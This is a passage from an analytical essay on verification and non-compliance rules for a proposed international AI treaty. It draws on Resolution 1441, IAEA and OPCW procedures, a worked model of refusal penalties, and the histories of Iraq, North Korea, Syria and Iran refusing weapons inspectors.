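Council members also disagreed about who could declare a breach. Paragraph 4 sends breaches to the Council "for assessment" under paragraphs 11 and 12. Paragraph 11 directs the heads of the two inspectorates to report any interference, and paragraph 12 commits the Council to meet when it receives a report. An earlier draft, on the website Al-Bab, had "paragraph 11 or 12". The change to "and" strengthened the case that every alleged breach had to go before the Council. Paragraph 12, as quoted in ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, covers reports under "paragraphs 4 or 11", which suggests that someone other than the inspectors could also report a breach. It requires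 the Council only to "consider the situation", not to decide anything.

On the day of the vote, China and Russia stressed that only the inspectorates could report violations. France welcomed the removal of any automatic use of force. The United States replied that nothing in the resolution prevented a state from acting to enforce UN resolutions. The Iraq Inquiry later found that the drafters had deliberately made the text ambiguous to secure agreement. The text left open how serious non-compliance had to be to count as a material breach, who would decide, and whether force would need a second resolution.

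In Britain, the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, alone decided that Iraq had committed further material breaches. On 14 March 2003 the Attorney General's office asked for confirmation that he believed this. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, Blair's office replied the next day that it was his "unequivocal view". The Inquiry called the reply perfunctory, found no other formal record of the decision, and concluded that the precise grounds for it remain unclear.

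The Council also had not settled what would happen if Iraq was merely late. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, argued that Iraq would not be in violation if it took more than 30 days to submit its declaration. Iraq submitted it on time, so the Council never had to resolve the question.

Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid much of this argument by writing "or" between the separate failures and naming the body that decides whether one has occurred. That body should have to publish the request, the deadline, the reply and its reasons. Precise wording can make agreement harder, as vague wording helped the Security Council adopt Resolution 1441 unanimously. But a vague rule only postpones the argument until a crisis, when there is less time to settle it.

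### From the inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct "forthwith" any non-compliance it finds, and reports it to the Security Council.

The state has to act at once, but the IAEA Statute sets no time limit on the Board's duty to report non-compliance to the Security Council (Goldschmidt 2008, *IAEA Safeguards*). The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 but did not ask the Director General to report the matter to the Council until 4 February 2006. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had headed the agency's safeguards department, thinks that Iran's cooperation had become a bargaining chip. If an AI treaty gave a state five days to answer but let its own council take four months to react, the stricter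 deadline would fall on the wrong party.

The Statute also does not define non-compliance, and the word does not appear in INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement. Fisher and Mayhew, in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, report long-standing questions about how serious a violation must be to count and whether the Director General may hold back an inspector's report. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can use the Article XII.C measures if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. A state can therefore be reported to the Security Council because inspectors could not reach a conclusion, even if nobody has proved that it moved material into a weapon.

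The Board has relied on different grounds in different cases. In 1991 it condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material. In 1993, after North Korea refused a special inspection, the Board found that it could not verify the country's nuclear material and reported North Korea.

Fisher and Mayhew consider "not able to verify" too broad a definition. Inspectors may be unable to reach a reactor in a war zone or in territory that another country has annexed, and neither case is cheating. The agency's staff included a reference to compliance in their draft of paragraph 19 but removed it after consulting member states. The final wording leaves the Director General and the Board to judge what counts as wilful.

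There is a good case for that discretion. The agency has reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. The Board reported Romania and Libya for information only. Romania's new government had asked for a special inspection in 1992 because it suspected the fallen Ceaușescu regime of hiding work on plutonium. The Board never referred some other states that had broken their agreements, apparently because they fixed the problem quickly or the violation caused little concern. A rigid definition might have put all of them in the same category as North Korea, and a government that expects such treatment has less reason to confess.

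Discretion also lets a state hope that its friends will call a refusal something milder than a breach. A treaty could limit this by stating in advance that failing to open a site within 24 hours is a breach. No vote would be needed, because whether the government met the deadline is a matter of record. The executive council would still have to judge how serious the refusal was and what an ambiguous training log proved.

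States have never used the arbitration clauses in their safeguards agreements, and INFCIRC/153 excludes disputes over diversion from arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that the agency could take a state to arbitration for hindering inspectors over a long period, though losing could damage the agency's credibility. For AI, a tribunal might settle a recurring dispute, such as whether the treaty covers a certain type of record. It would be too slow for an urgent request if just appointing its members could take two months, as it can under INFCIRC/153.

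### How long a state has to answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party up to 10 days to answer another party's request for clarification. Article XI of MIRI's draft gives the party under suspicion 5 days, and requires it to acknowledge the request within 36 hours. The note on precedent in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies attributes the shorter period to the speed of digital developments and warns that even 5 days may be too long.

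During these periods, the 10,000 H100s in the unregistered warehouse described earlier would, at full speed, complete a run of 10^24 FLOP about every 28 hours.

| Rule | Time allowed | Complete runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Access for inspectors under MIRI's Article X.3 | 24 hours after the council's call | 0 |
| Acknowledgement under MIRI's Article XI | 36 hours | 1 |
| Clarification under MIRI's Article XI | 5 days | 4 |
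| Clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | 8 |
| Iraq's declaration under Resolution 1441 | 30 days | 25 |
| Normal wait before suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention | At least 3 months | About 77 |

No deadline for a written answer would stop a run at such a site, since even the 36-hour acknowledgement leaves time for one. But a short deadline can force the government to commit to an explanation before it sees the accuser's evidence. If inspectors later find the chips, a false explanation is a second violation.

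The nuclear system has no comparable deadline. The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA ask a state to expand on or clarify its declarations, but Goldschmidt notes that it sets no time limit for answering or providing documents. He proposed a 24-hour limit for providing information and access to places, people and documents, but only for states that the agency had already found in non-compliance, and only while questions about them remained open. An AI treaty could similarly set two limits, several days normally and one day for a party with a recent violation.

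Three gaps in Article XI matter more than the choice between 5 and 10 days. The article does not define a clarification, so a one-line denial might count as one. It sets no deadline for the council to decide whether there was a violation. It also does not limit how many concerns a party may raise, so a hostile government could send dozens at once to make its rival miss a deadline.

The draft is also unclear about whether missing the deadline is itself a violation. Article X.2 explicitly calls mistreatment of whistleblowers "a violation of this Agreement", but the draft doesn't say the same of a late answer under Article XI or a refused inspection under Article X.3. Answering on time and accepting inspections are obligations, so failing to do either is presumably a violation, but the suspected state could argue that the drafters would have said so if they had meant it, as they did for whistleblowers.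 The draft also doesn't list Article X among the articles whose violation can justify its most forceful responses, which range from cyber-attacks to air strikes. One added sentence could settle whether refusing an inspection is a violation. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines partly so that governments would wait for the council's ruling before taking such action, and a government is more likely to wait if it knows what the council can rule on.

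The treaty should set different deadlines for different requests. An operator can stop deleting logs within an hour and count its chips within a day, but it may need a week to explain why a job ran eight months ago, especially if the engineer responsible has left. If the treaty requires everything within 24 hours and penalizes every error, an honest government will either answer carelessly or miss the deadline. The treaty should give governments a few days to correct a mistake without penalty, unless inspectors can show that the mistake was deliberate.

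### Extensions, partial answers, technical failures and companies that refuse

A government may need more time to answer a request, but it could also use that time to hide evidence. To reduce this risk, the inspection body can grant extensions only on conditions. The government would have to ask before the deadline, explain the delay and hand over whatever was ready. It would also have to let inspectors either seal the servers or copy the logs to storage locked by both sides. If it refused both, the inspection body could fairly treat its request for more time as a refusal to cooperate.

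The treaty should require a government that supplies only some of the requested records to list what is missing, who holds it and when it will arrive. Suppose inspectors ask for 30 days of logs from 20 halls and receive them for 19. A training run could fit in the missing hall. If the government declared the gap, it would be late with one hall's logs, but if it presented the 19 halls as the whole site, it would have made a false statement.

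Treaty law offers little guidance on what should follow when a state answers late because its servers failed. Article 61 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a state to withdraw from a treaty it can no longer perform because something indispensable has permanently disappeared, or to suspend the treaty if the problem is temporary. A state cannot rely on the article if its own breach caused the problem. Losing a month of logs would hardly justify leaving an AI treaty, and the convention does not settle whether the loss excuses a late answer.

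A treaty could instead require the operator to prove the loss by other means. A disk failure leaves a damaged disk, a repair order and usually a backup, which the operator could hand over along with electricity bills and network records for the missing period. Inspectors could also re-run some of the declared jobs. If doubts remained, the chips would stay off until inspectors could monitor them, but the council would record no violation. Repeated failures would deserve more suspicion. If a site lost its logs in three of the four months that inspectors asked about, and in no other month, the losses would probably not be due to chance.

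When a company refuses, its government remains responsible. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If an American judge denied a warrant for a data centre, or Congress had never passed an implementing law, the United States would still breach a duty to open the site. The rule prevents a state from passing a law that forbids companies to cooperate and then citing that law as an excuse, though it may seem harsh to a government that did its best.

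A treaty can still distinguish a government that is trying to make a company comply from one that is using the company's refusal as an excuse. It could allow a short fixed period for court proceedings, perhaps the three days that Euratom's court has, if the government applied for an order on the first day and secured the records. If the company still hadn't complied when the period ended, the state would be in breach whatever the court had done. The council could then consider the government's efforts when deciding how to respond. A state-owned company should get no extra time, because its refusal is the government's own.

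### An illustration: what it costs to refuse

A hypothetical example shows how a penalty for refusal might affect governments' choices. Suppose that any state that admits inspectors suffers a loss *C* from exposed secrets. A state that has broken the main rule also faces an expected loss of *d* × *V*, where *d* is the chance that the inspectors detect the violation and *V* is the penalty for it. If the penalty for refusing is *R*, a compliant state admits the inspectors once *R* is at least *C*, and a state in violation does so once *R* is at least *C* + *d* × *V*.

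Let *d* be 0.6 and *V* be 100, so a violator's expected penalty is 60. Some states have secrets worth 20 and others have secrets worth 70.

| State | Cost of exposed secrets (*C*) | Expected penalty (*d* × *V*) | Admits inspectors once *R* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, few secrets | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Violator, few secrets | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Honest, many secrets | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Violator, many secrets | 70 | 60 | 130 |

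If a state loses only 10 by refusing, all four states refuse, and the inspection body learns nothing from a refusal. If it loses 50, only the honest state with few secrets grants access. Suppose the body asks 100 states for access, 10 of them violators, and half of each group have many secrets. It would receive 55 refusals, 45 from honest states and 10 from violators. A refusing state would have about an 18 per cent chance of being a violator, which is higher than the 10 per cent for all states but far from proof.

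When *R* is 75, both kinds of honest state admit inspectors and both kinds of violator refuse, so in this example a refusal would prove a violation. But this works only when *R* is between 70 and 80, and a real inspection body would not know how much states would lose by admitting inspectors well enough to set *R* so exactly. If some honest states had secrets worth 90, no value of *R* would separate honest states from violators, because a penalty high enough to make those honest states admit inspectors would also make violators with few secrets admit them.

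The penalty for refusing an inspection is meant to get inspectors admitted so that they can look for evidence. A violator that admits them has a 60 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty therefore has to be higher than the value of an honest state's secrets, but it does not have to make every refusal proof of guilt.

If refusal carries the same penalty as a proven violation, *R* is 100. Both kinds of honest state then admit inspectors. So does the violator with few secrets, because its expected loss from inspection is 80, less than the certain penalty of 100. The violator with many secrets refuses and accepts the penalty. The rule works well on these figures, but an honest government whose military data centre held secrets worth 120 would also refuse, and the council would punish it for an illegal training run that never took place.

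Cutting *C* is often better than raising *R*. If managed access reduced *C*, the loss from exposed secrets, from 70 to 20, a penalty of 20 would be enough to get an honest state to let inspectors in. If *d* rose to 0.9, the violator with few secrets would expect to lose 110 by admitting inspectors, so it would refuse when *R* was 100. Better detection would therefore lead more violators to refuse, and a treaty that strengthened its inspections would also need to raise its penalty for refusal.

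The calculation leaves out delay, which would often serve a violator better than admitting inspectors at once or refusing them. Suppose that five days of deleting logs cut the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.2. The violator with few secrets would then lose 40 instead of 80 by admitting inspectors late. It would gain by waiting unless the penalty for lateness was at least 40. An honest state would have no logs to delete and would gain much less from the delay. This is a strong reason to penalise lateness separately, even when inspectors eventually get in.

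A violator may also want time to finish its model. If the finished model is worth 50 and only detection would stop the training run, the penalty needed to make the violator with few secrets admit inspectors rises from 80 to 110. If the builders expected the model to be decisive, the penalty needed could be far higher than any that other governments could credibly threaten.

Honest states also risk being wrongly accused. If inspectors accuse an innocent state 10 per cent of the time, admitting them adds 10 to its expected loss. The penalty for refusal is also uncertain. If allies on the council have an even chance of blocking a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is only 50, and the honest state with many secrets will refuse inspection. Governments don't always calculate this way, though. Some refuse because admitting a rival's inspectors would look like surrender at home, and some may want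 their enemies to believe they have a weapon when they do not.

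## What happened when states refused inspectors: Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

In the worked example, a refusal was weak evidence of guilt unless the penalty for refusing fell within a narrow range. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran have all refused real inspectors, and in each case at least some of the facts came out afterwards. These cases show what the refusals concealed, how long other governments took to respond, and whether the response gained inspectors access.

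### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Resolution 687, passed on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM and the IAEA would then inspect them and supervise their destruction.

Iraq was blocking searches by June. Guards kept an IAEA team out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib, and on 28 June soldiers at Fallujah fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks driving away. The trucks were carrying calutrons, which use magnets to enrich uranium. In July Iraq admitted to a secret enrichment programme. In September, inspectors found papers describing work on a nuclear weapon and refused to give them back. Iraqi troops held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days before letting it leave with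 the documents.

In July 1992, Iraq refused to let inspectors into the Agriculture Ministry, which they believed held weapons records. The inspectors waited outside for 17 days, until threats from demonstrators drove them off. Iraq let in a new team, with no Americans, on 28 July, 23 days after the first attempt. The team found no weapons records, and nobody could tell whether the Iraqis had used the delay to remove them.

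Inspectors learned the most about Iraq's biological weapons from a defector. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a farm where they collected more than half a million pages of documents. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had already destroyed its banned weapons, but few governments were ready to believe this after Iraq's four years of false declarations.

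By late 1997 the dispute had moved to what Iraq called presidential sites, which it said inspectors could not enter. The United States and Britain sent forces to the Gulf. On 23 February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, signed a memorandum in Baghdad with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Iraq again promised unrestricted access, but senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at eight presidential sites. Iraq opened the sites as promised, but the first visit was not until 26 March, which gave it a month to prepare them. The inspectors found many of the buildings empty of papers and computers.

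The agreement lasted less than six months. On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped all inspections except monitoring at known sites, and on 31 October it ended its cooperation with UNSCOM. On 5 November the Security Council itself found Iraq in breach, unanimously condemning its decision as a flagrant violation in Resolution 1205. Iraq backed down on 14 November, when American bombers were already in the air. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British forces began four days of bombing.

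Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years, apart from brief IAEA checks on declared uranium. In December 1999 the Council created UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none with 4 abstentions, and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated with it. Iraq refused, and accepted inspectors only on 16 September 2002, as the United States was preparing to invade. The Council set their powers in Resolution 1441, which passed 15–0, and inspections began on 27 November.

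This time Iraq opened nearly every site promptly, although its scientists rarely agreed to private interviews. The inspectors found that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq started destroying its stock on 1 March 2003. On 7 March UNMOVIC's Hans Blix told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

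The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended, and meanwhile wanted Iran to think he might still be armed. Because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons without inspectors present, by 2002 it could not easily have proved that they were gone, even if it had wanted to.

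### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990, but samples from the IAEA's first inspections indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like hidden stores of the resulting waste, which inspectors could use to work out how much plutonium the country had made.

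On 9 February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work. The Board of Governors repeated the demand on 25 February and gave the country a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the request, by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and 4 abstentions. On 11 May the Security Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to stay in the treaty and comply, but imposed no penalty. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of the notice period left.

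The inspectors never saw the two sites. In the spring of 1994, North Korea also unloaded its reactor without letting them take measurements that might have revealed its past output. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA staff monitored the frozen plants for eight years, but the deal postponed the disputed inspection until builders had made substantial progress on the new reactors, which never happened.

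That arrangement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal, which it claimed would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The Board reported the country to the Security Council on 12 February, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Council discussed the matter in April and took no action.

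The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The vote was unanimous and came within a week of the test. In 2010 the government showed an American scientist a working enrichment plant, which suggested that the 2002 accusation was broadly right. Nobody outside the country has established how much plutonium it had separated before 1992, which the special inspection was supposed to determine.

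### Syria, 2008 to 2025

Syria refused two inspectorates, over a suspected reactor and over chemical weapons.

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, in September 2007. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, and the agency asked for a visit in May. Syria allowed one in June, but by then it had cleared the rubble and put up another building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria then refused a second visit and would not open three other places that the agency thought might be connected to the site.

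The IAEA kept asking for access for almost three years without invoking its right to a special inspection. In May 2011 its Director General concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China had voted against, and either could veto any response by the Council. The Council discussed Syria behind closed doors in July and took no action.

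The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 let the inspectors in. The agency reported in September 2025 that samples from one of the three other places contained many particles of processed uranium. The new government said it had no information that could explain the particles.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2020 investigators from the OPCW, which administers the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. Syria had refused to deal with the investigators or let them into the country. On 9 July the OPCW's executive council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them.

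Syria let the deadline pass. On 21 April 2021 the conference of all the convention's parties, where no state has a veto, voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote or hold office in the OPCW. Inspectors gained nothing from the suspension while Assad remained in power. After he fell, the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 possible chemical-weapons sites, on top of the 26 that his government had declared.

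### Iran, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material at four places. According to the Director General's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, inspectors sampled a warehouse site in Turquzabad in February 2019. Satellite images had shown people scraping the ground there since November 2018, but the samples still contained uranium particles. In January 2020 Iran refused access to two more places, Varamin and Marivan. It let inspectors in that August, two months after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising it. The inspectors found uranium particles at both places, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. They did not ask to visit the fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it.

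Iran had let the inspectors into all three places but would not credibly explain what they found. It eventually gave a possible explanation for Marivan, and the agency closed that question. Iran said in 2023 that it had tried everything to find the origin of the particles at the other two. It also suspended a rule requiring it to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule it preferred normally gives the agency only 180 days' warning before nuclear material arrives at the plant.

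In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. The IAEA acknowledged in its report that the agreement formally allows this, but complained that it seriously affected inspections, especially at the enrichment plants. The agency could still send inspectors, but not some of those who knew the plants best. Iran rejected repeated requests to reverse the decision.

The Board passed nine resolutions on Iran between 2020 and 2026:

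| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2020 | 25–2–7 | Called for access to two sites |
| 8 June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Expressed concern at poor cooperation |
| 17 November 2022 | 26–2–5 | Called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent" |
| 5 June 2024 | 20–2–12 | Repeated this and asked Iran to readmit the inspectors it had removed |
| 21 November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Ordered a full assessment |
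| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Asked for an account of the enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Regretted a year without remedy |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The IAEA's full assessment of Iran appeared on 31 May 2025. It contained clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The IAEA concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an organised programme that ended in the early 2000s.

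In its resolution of 12 June, the IAEA Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time amounted to non-compliance. The Board treated poor cooperation as the violation and did not claim that Iran was building a weapon. It declared that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Such a campaign takes more than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the finding caused the war. But Iran has cited the timing ever since to argue that the Board's resolutions are a pretext for attack. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, the war of 2026 also began a day after an IAEA report described new activity near the bombed sites.

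Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) says Iran did so because the agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because it was concerned for the sites' safety. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that inspectors missed a visit planned for the next day. It adds that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

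UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025. The Security Council had suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extra inspections. Under the Council's terms, they would resume 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August. A resolution to continue the suspension failed on 19 September, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions. China and Russia could not veto the return of sanctions, because it did not require a vote in favour. Both countries deny that it was lawful.

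By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the plants that the attacks had missed, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). He had also agreed with Iran on steps towards inspecting the bombed plants. Iran cancelled that agreement after the Board's November resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In a letter of 2 February 2026, quoted by Newsday, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The new war started on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

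An interim deal between the United States and Iran briefly seemed to offer a way for inspectors to return. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported on 24 June that Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this could happen only after a final agreement. No final agreement followed. On 9 September, almost 15 months after finding Iran in non-compliance, the Board reported the country to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the Arms Control Association (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China reject the referral's legal basis. Both had voted for the previous referral, in February 2006, and later for sanctions.

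Iran's position has since hardened. In its November report, the IAEA suggested gradual, technical steps and noted that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in recent months, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war ended for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suspected the inspectors really wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked. Two weeks later the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the agency must first condemn the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*.

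The present state of Iran's nuclear programme is still unknown. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first war began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants.

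Gharibabadi's suspicion has some basis. An inspector's report on a bombed plant would show the attackers what had survived, and Donald Trump was openly discussing further strikes in September. That is a reason to keep inspectors away from damaged buildings for a time, and a weaker reason to withhold a written inventory, though even an inventory would help someone choose targets. Both an honest government under bombardment and one moving uranium to a secret plant might behave much as Iran has.

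### Did refusal indicate a violation?

The table compares five disputes, with Syria's two shown separately.

| Dispute | From request or refusal to decision | Vote | Access afterwards | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1998 | 3 months | Security Council, 15–0 | Restored for a month, then lost for almost 4 years | No stockpiles |
| North Korea, 1993 | 51 days | IAEA Board, 28–2–4 | Never to the two sites | Nuclear test in 2006; early plutonium still unknown |
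| Syria, reactor | 3 years | IAEA Board, 17–6–11 | Only after the government fell | More processed uranium |
| Syria, chemical weapons | 9 months | OPCW conference, 87–15–34 | Only after the government fell | Over 100 possible undeclared sites |
| Iran | 6 years | IAEA Board, 19–3–11 | Reduced, after military attacks | Old undeclared work; present position unknown |

Refusal usually accompanied a real violation, but not always the one the accusers feared. In 1991, Iraq was hiding the equipment that inspectors were looking for. In 1998, it behaved in much the same way but had no stockpiles to hide. Anyone who judged its behavior in 1998 by what happened in 1991 would have wrongly concluded that it did.

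These governments were often hiding old violations. North Korea was hiding its past plutonium production, and Iran was hiding the remains of a programme that had stopped by the early 2000s. A government may obstruct inspectors for years, even after giving up the forbidden work, because an honest answer would expose an earlier lie. An AI treaty would face the same problem if a party carried out one illegal training run and then stopped. Governments would have less reason to keep obstructing inspectors if the treaty gave them a period to correct old declarations without penalty.

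These cases do not show how likely a refusing state is to be guilty. They became famous because inspectors already had strong evidence and the refusals lasted for years. Disputes that end quietly rarely enter such lists. In 2004 Brazil stopped IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting its own technology. The two sides agreed on a partial view within the year, and no weapons programme came to light. A fair sample would include many more disputes like this, and refusal would look less incriminating.

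It would also have to include violations that involved no refusal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements and their failures. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly developed germ weapons under the convention until defectors exposed it, and it never had to refuse an inspection.

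### What got inspectors back in

Inspectors in Iraq had the broadest rights of any discussed here. Those rights stayed the same whether or not Iraq complied, but the threat of force changed. Iraq gave way in November 1998 with bombers approaching, and again in 2002 as an invasion force assembled. North Korea had accepted the IAEA's right to special inspections in its agreement with the agency, but it refused the first one.

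Carrying out the threat usually reduced inspectors' access. A few days of air strikes in January 1993 did make Iraq let UNSCOM's aircraft fly again. But the bombing of December 1998 ended inspections for almost four years, the invasion of 2003 stopped them before they were finished, and after the attacks on Iran in 2025 the IAEA could no longer monitor the uranium that mattered most. A government that cooperates to avoid an attack has little reason to keep cooperating once it has been attacked.

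None of the IAEA Board's formal findings against North Korea, Syria or Iran got inspectors into the disputed sites. Softer pressure worked at least once, when Iran let inspectors into Varamin and Marivan after the June 2020 resolution, which made no finding. Iran still had the 2015 deal to protect then, and may have thought a small concession would be enough. But these cases cannot separate the effect of a finding from the effect of the dispute that led to it. The Board makes findings when persuasion has already failed, so these were the disputes least likely to end well.

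Vetoes are only part of the explanation. Russia and China protected Syria in the Security Council, but they could not stop the OPCW's conference from suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021 or UN sanctions from returning to Iran in 2025. Neither penalty restored access. Losing its OPCW vote hardly mattered to a Syrian government fighting for survival, and Iran was already under heavy American sanctions and had just been at war. Even if an AI treaty's procedures allowed no vetoes, its penalties could still be too small, or come too late, to change a government's mind.

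Negotiated deals achieved more. The Agreed Framework kept inspectors at Yongbyon for eight years. Under the 2015 deal, Iran applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, from January 2016 until February 2021. Both governments received something in return, which is the main objection to relying on deals. North Korea obtained fuel oil after refusing an inspection that compliant states would have accepted without compensation. Deals can also leave the original question unanswered, as the Agreed Framework did, and they last only if the other side keeps to them. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, when Iran was still complying according to IAEA reports cited by Wasil and colleagues.

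### Wasil's lessons for AI

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), a separate essay by the case studies' lead author, applies them to AI. Wasil argues that the IAEA and the OPCW are valuable because they supply trusted technical information, but that they cannot force anyone to obey. Governments, above all the major powers, decide what happens after a violation. He points to Syria, where Russia blocked stronger measures, and to the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

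The record since 2024 supports most of this, and the Iranian case has become a harsher example than the one he described. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention no party may lose its membership, so he is wrong to write that the OPCW can remove a member. Suspending a state's rights, as the conference did to Syria, is close to the most the organisation can do by itself.

Russia's refusal may be the most relevant to an agreement between the United States and China. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, both sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia then declined to resume them, and in January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was non-compliant. The next month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June. Wasil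 and colleagues note that both governments promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, though without inspections neither could fully check that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

New START had no council to make a finding of noncompliance and no higher authority to receive a report. Its joint commission worked by consensus, so Russia could not have been outvoted, and Russia had stopped attending. The United States and Russia could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but satellites would reveal much less about compliance with an AI limit. If either country stopped admitting inspectors under an AI agreement, its promise to respect the limits would therefore provide less assurance than Russia's did under New START.

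Wasil doesn't think such lapses make agreements pointless. He writes that compliance rises and falls with governments' attitudes and incentives, and that decades of good behaviour can include periods of friction. An AI agreement would only need to hold while researchers, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, learned how to build advanced AI safely, which he suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

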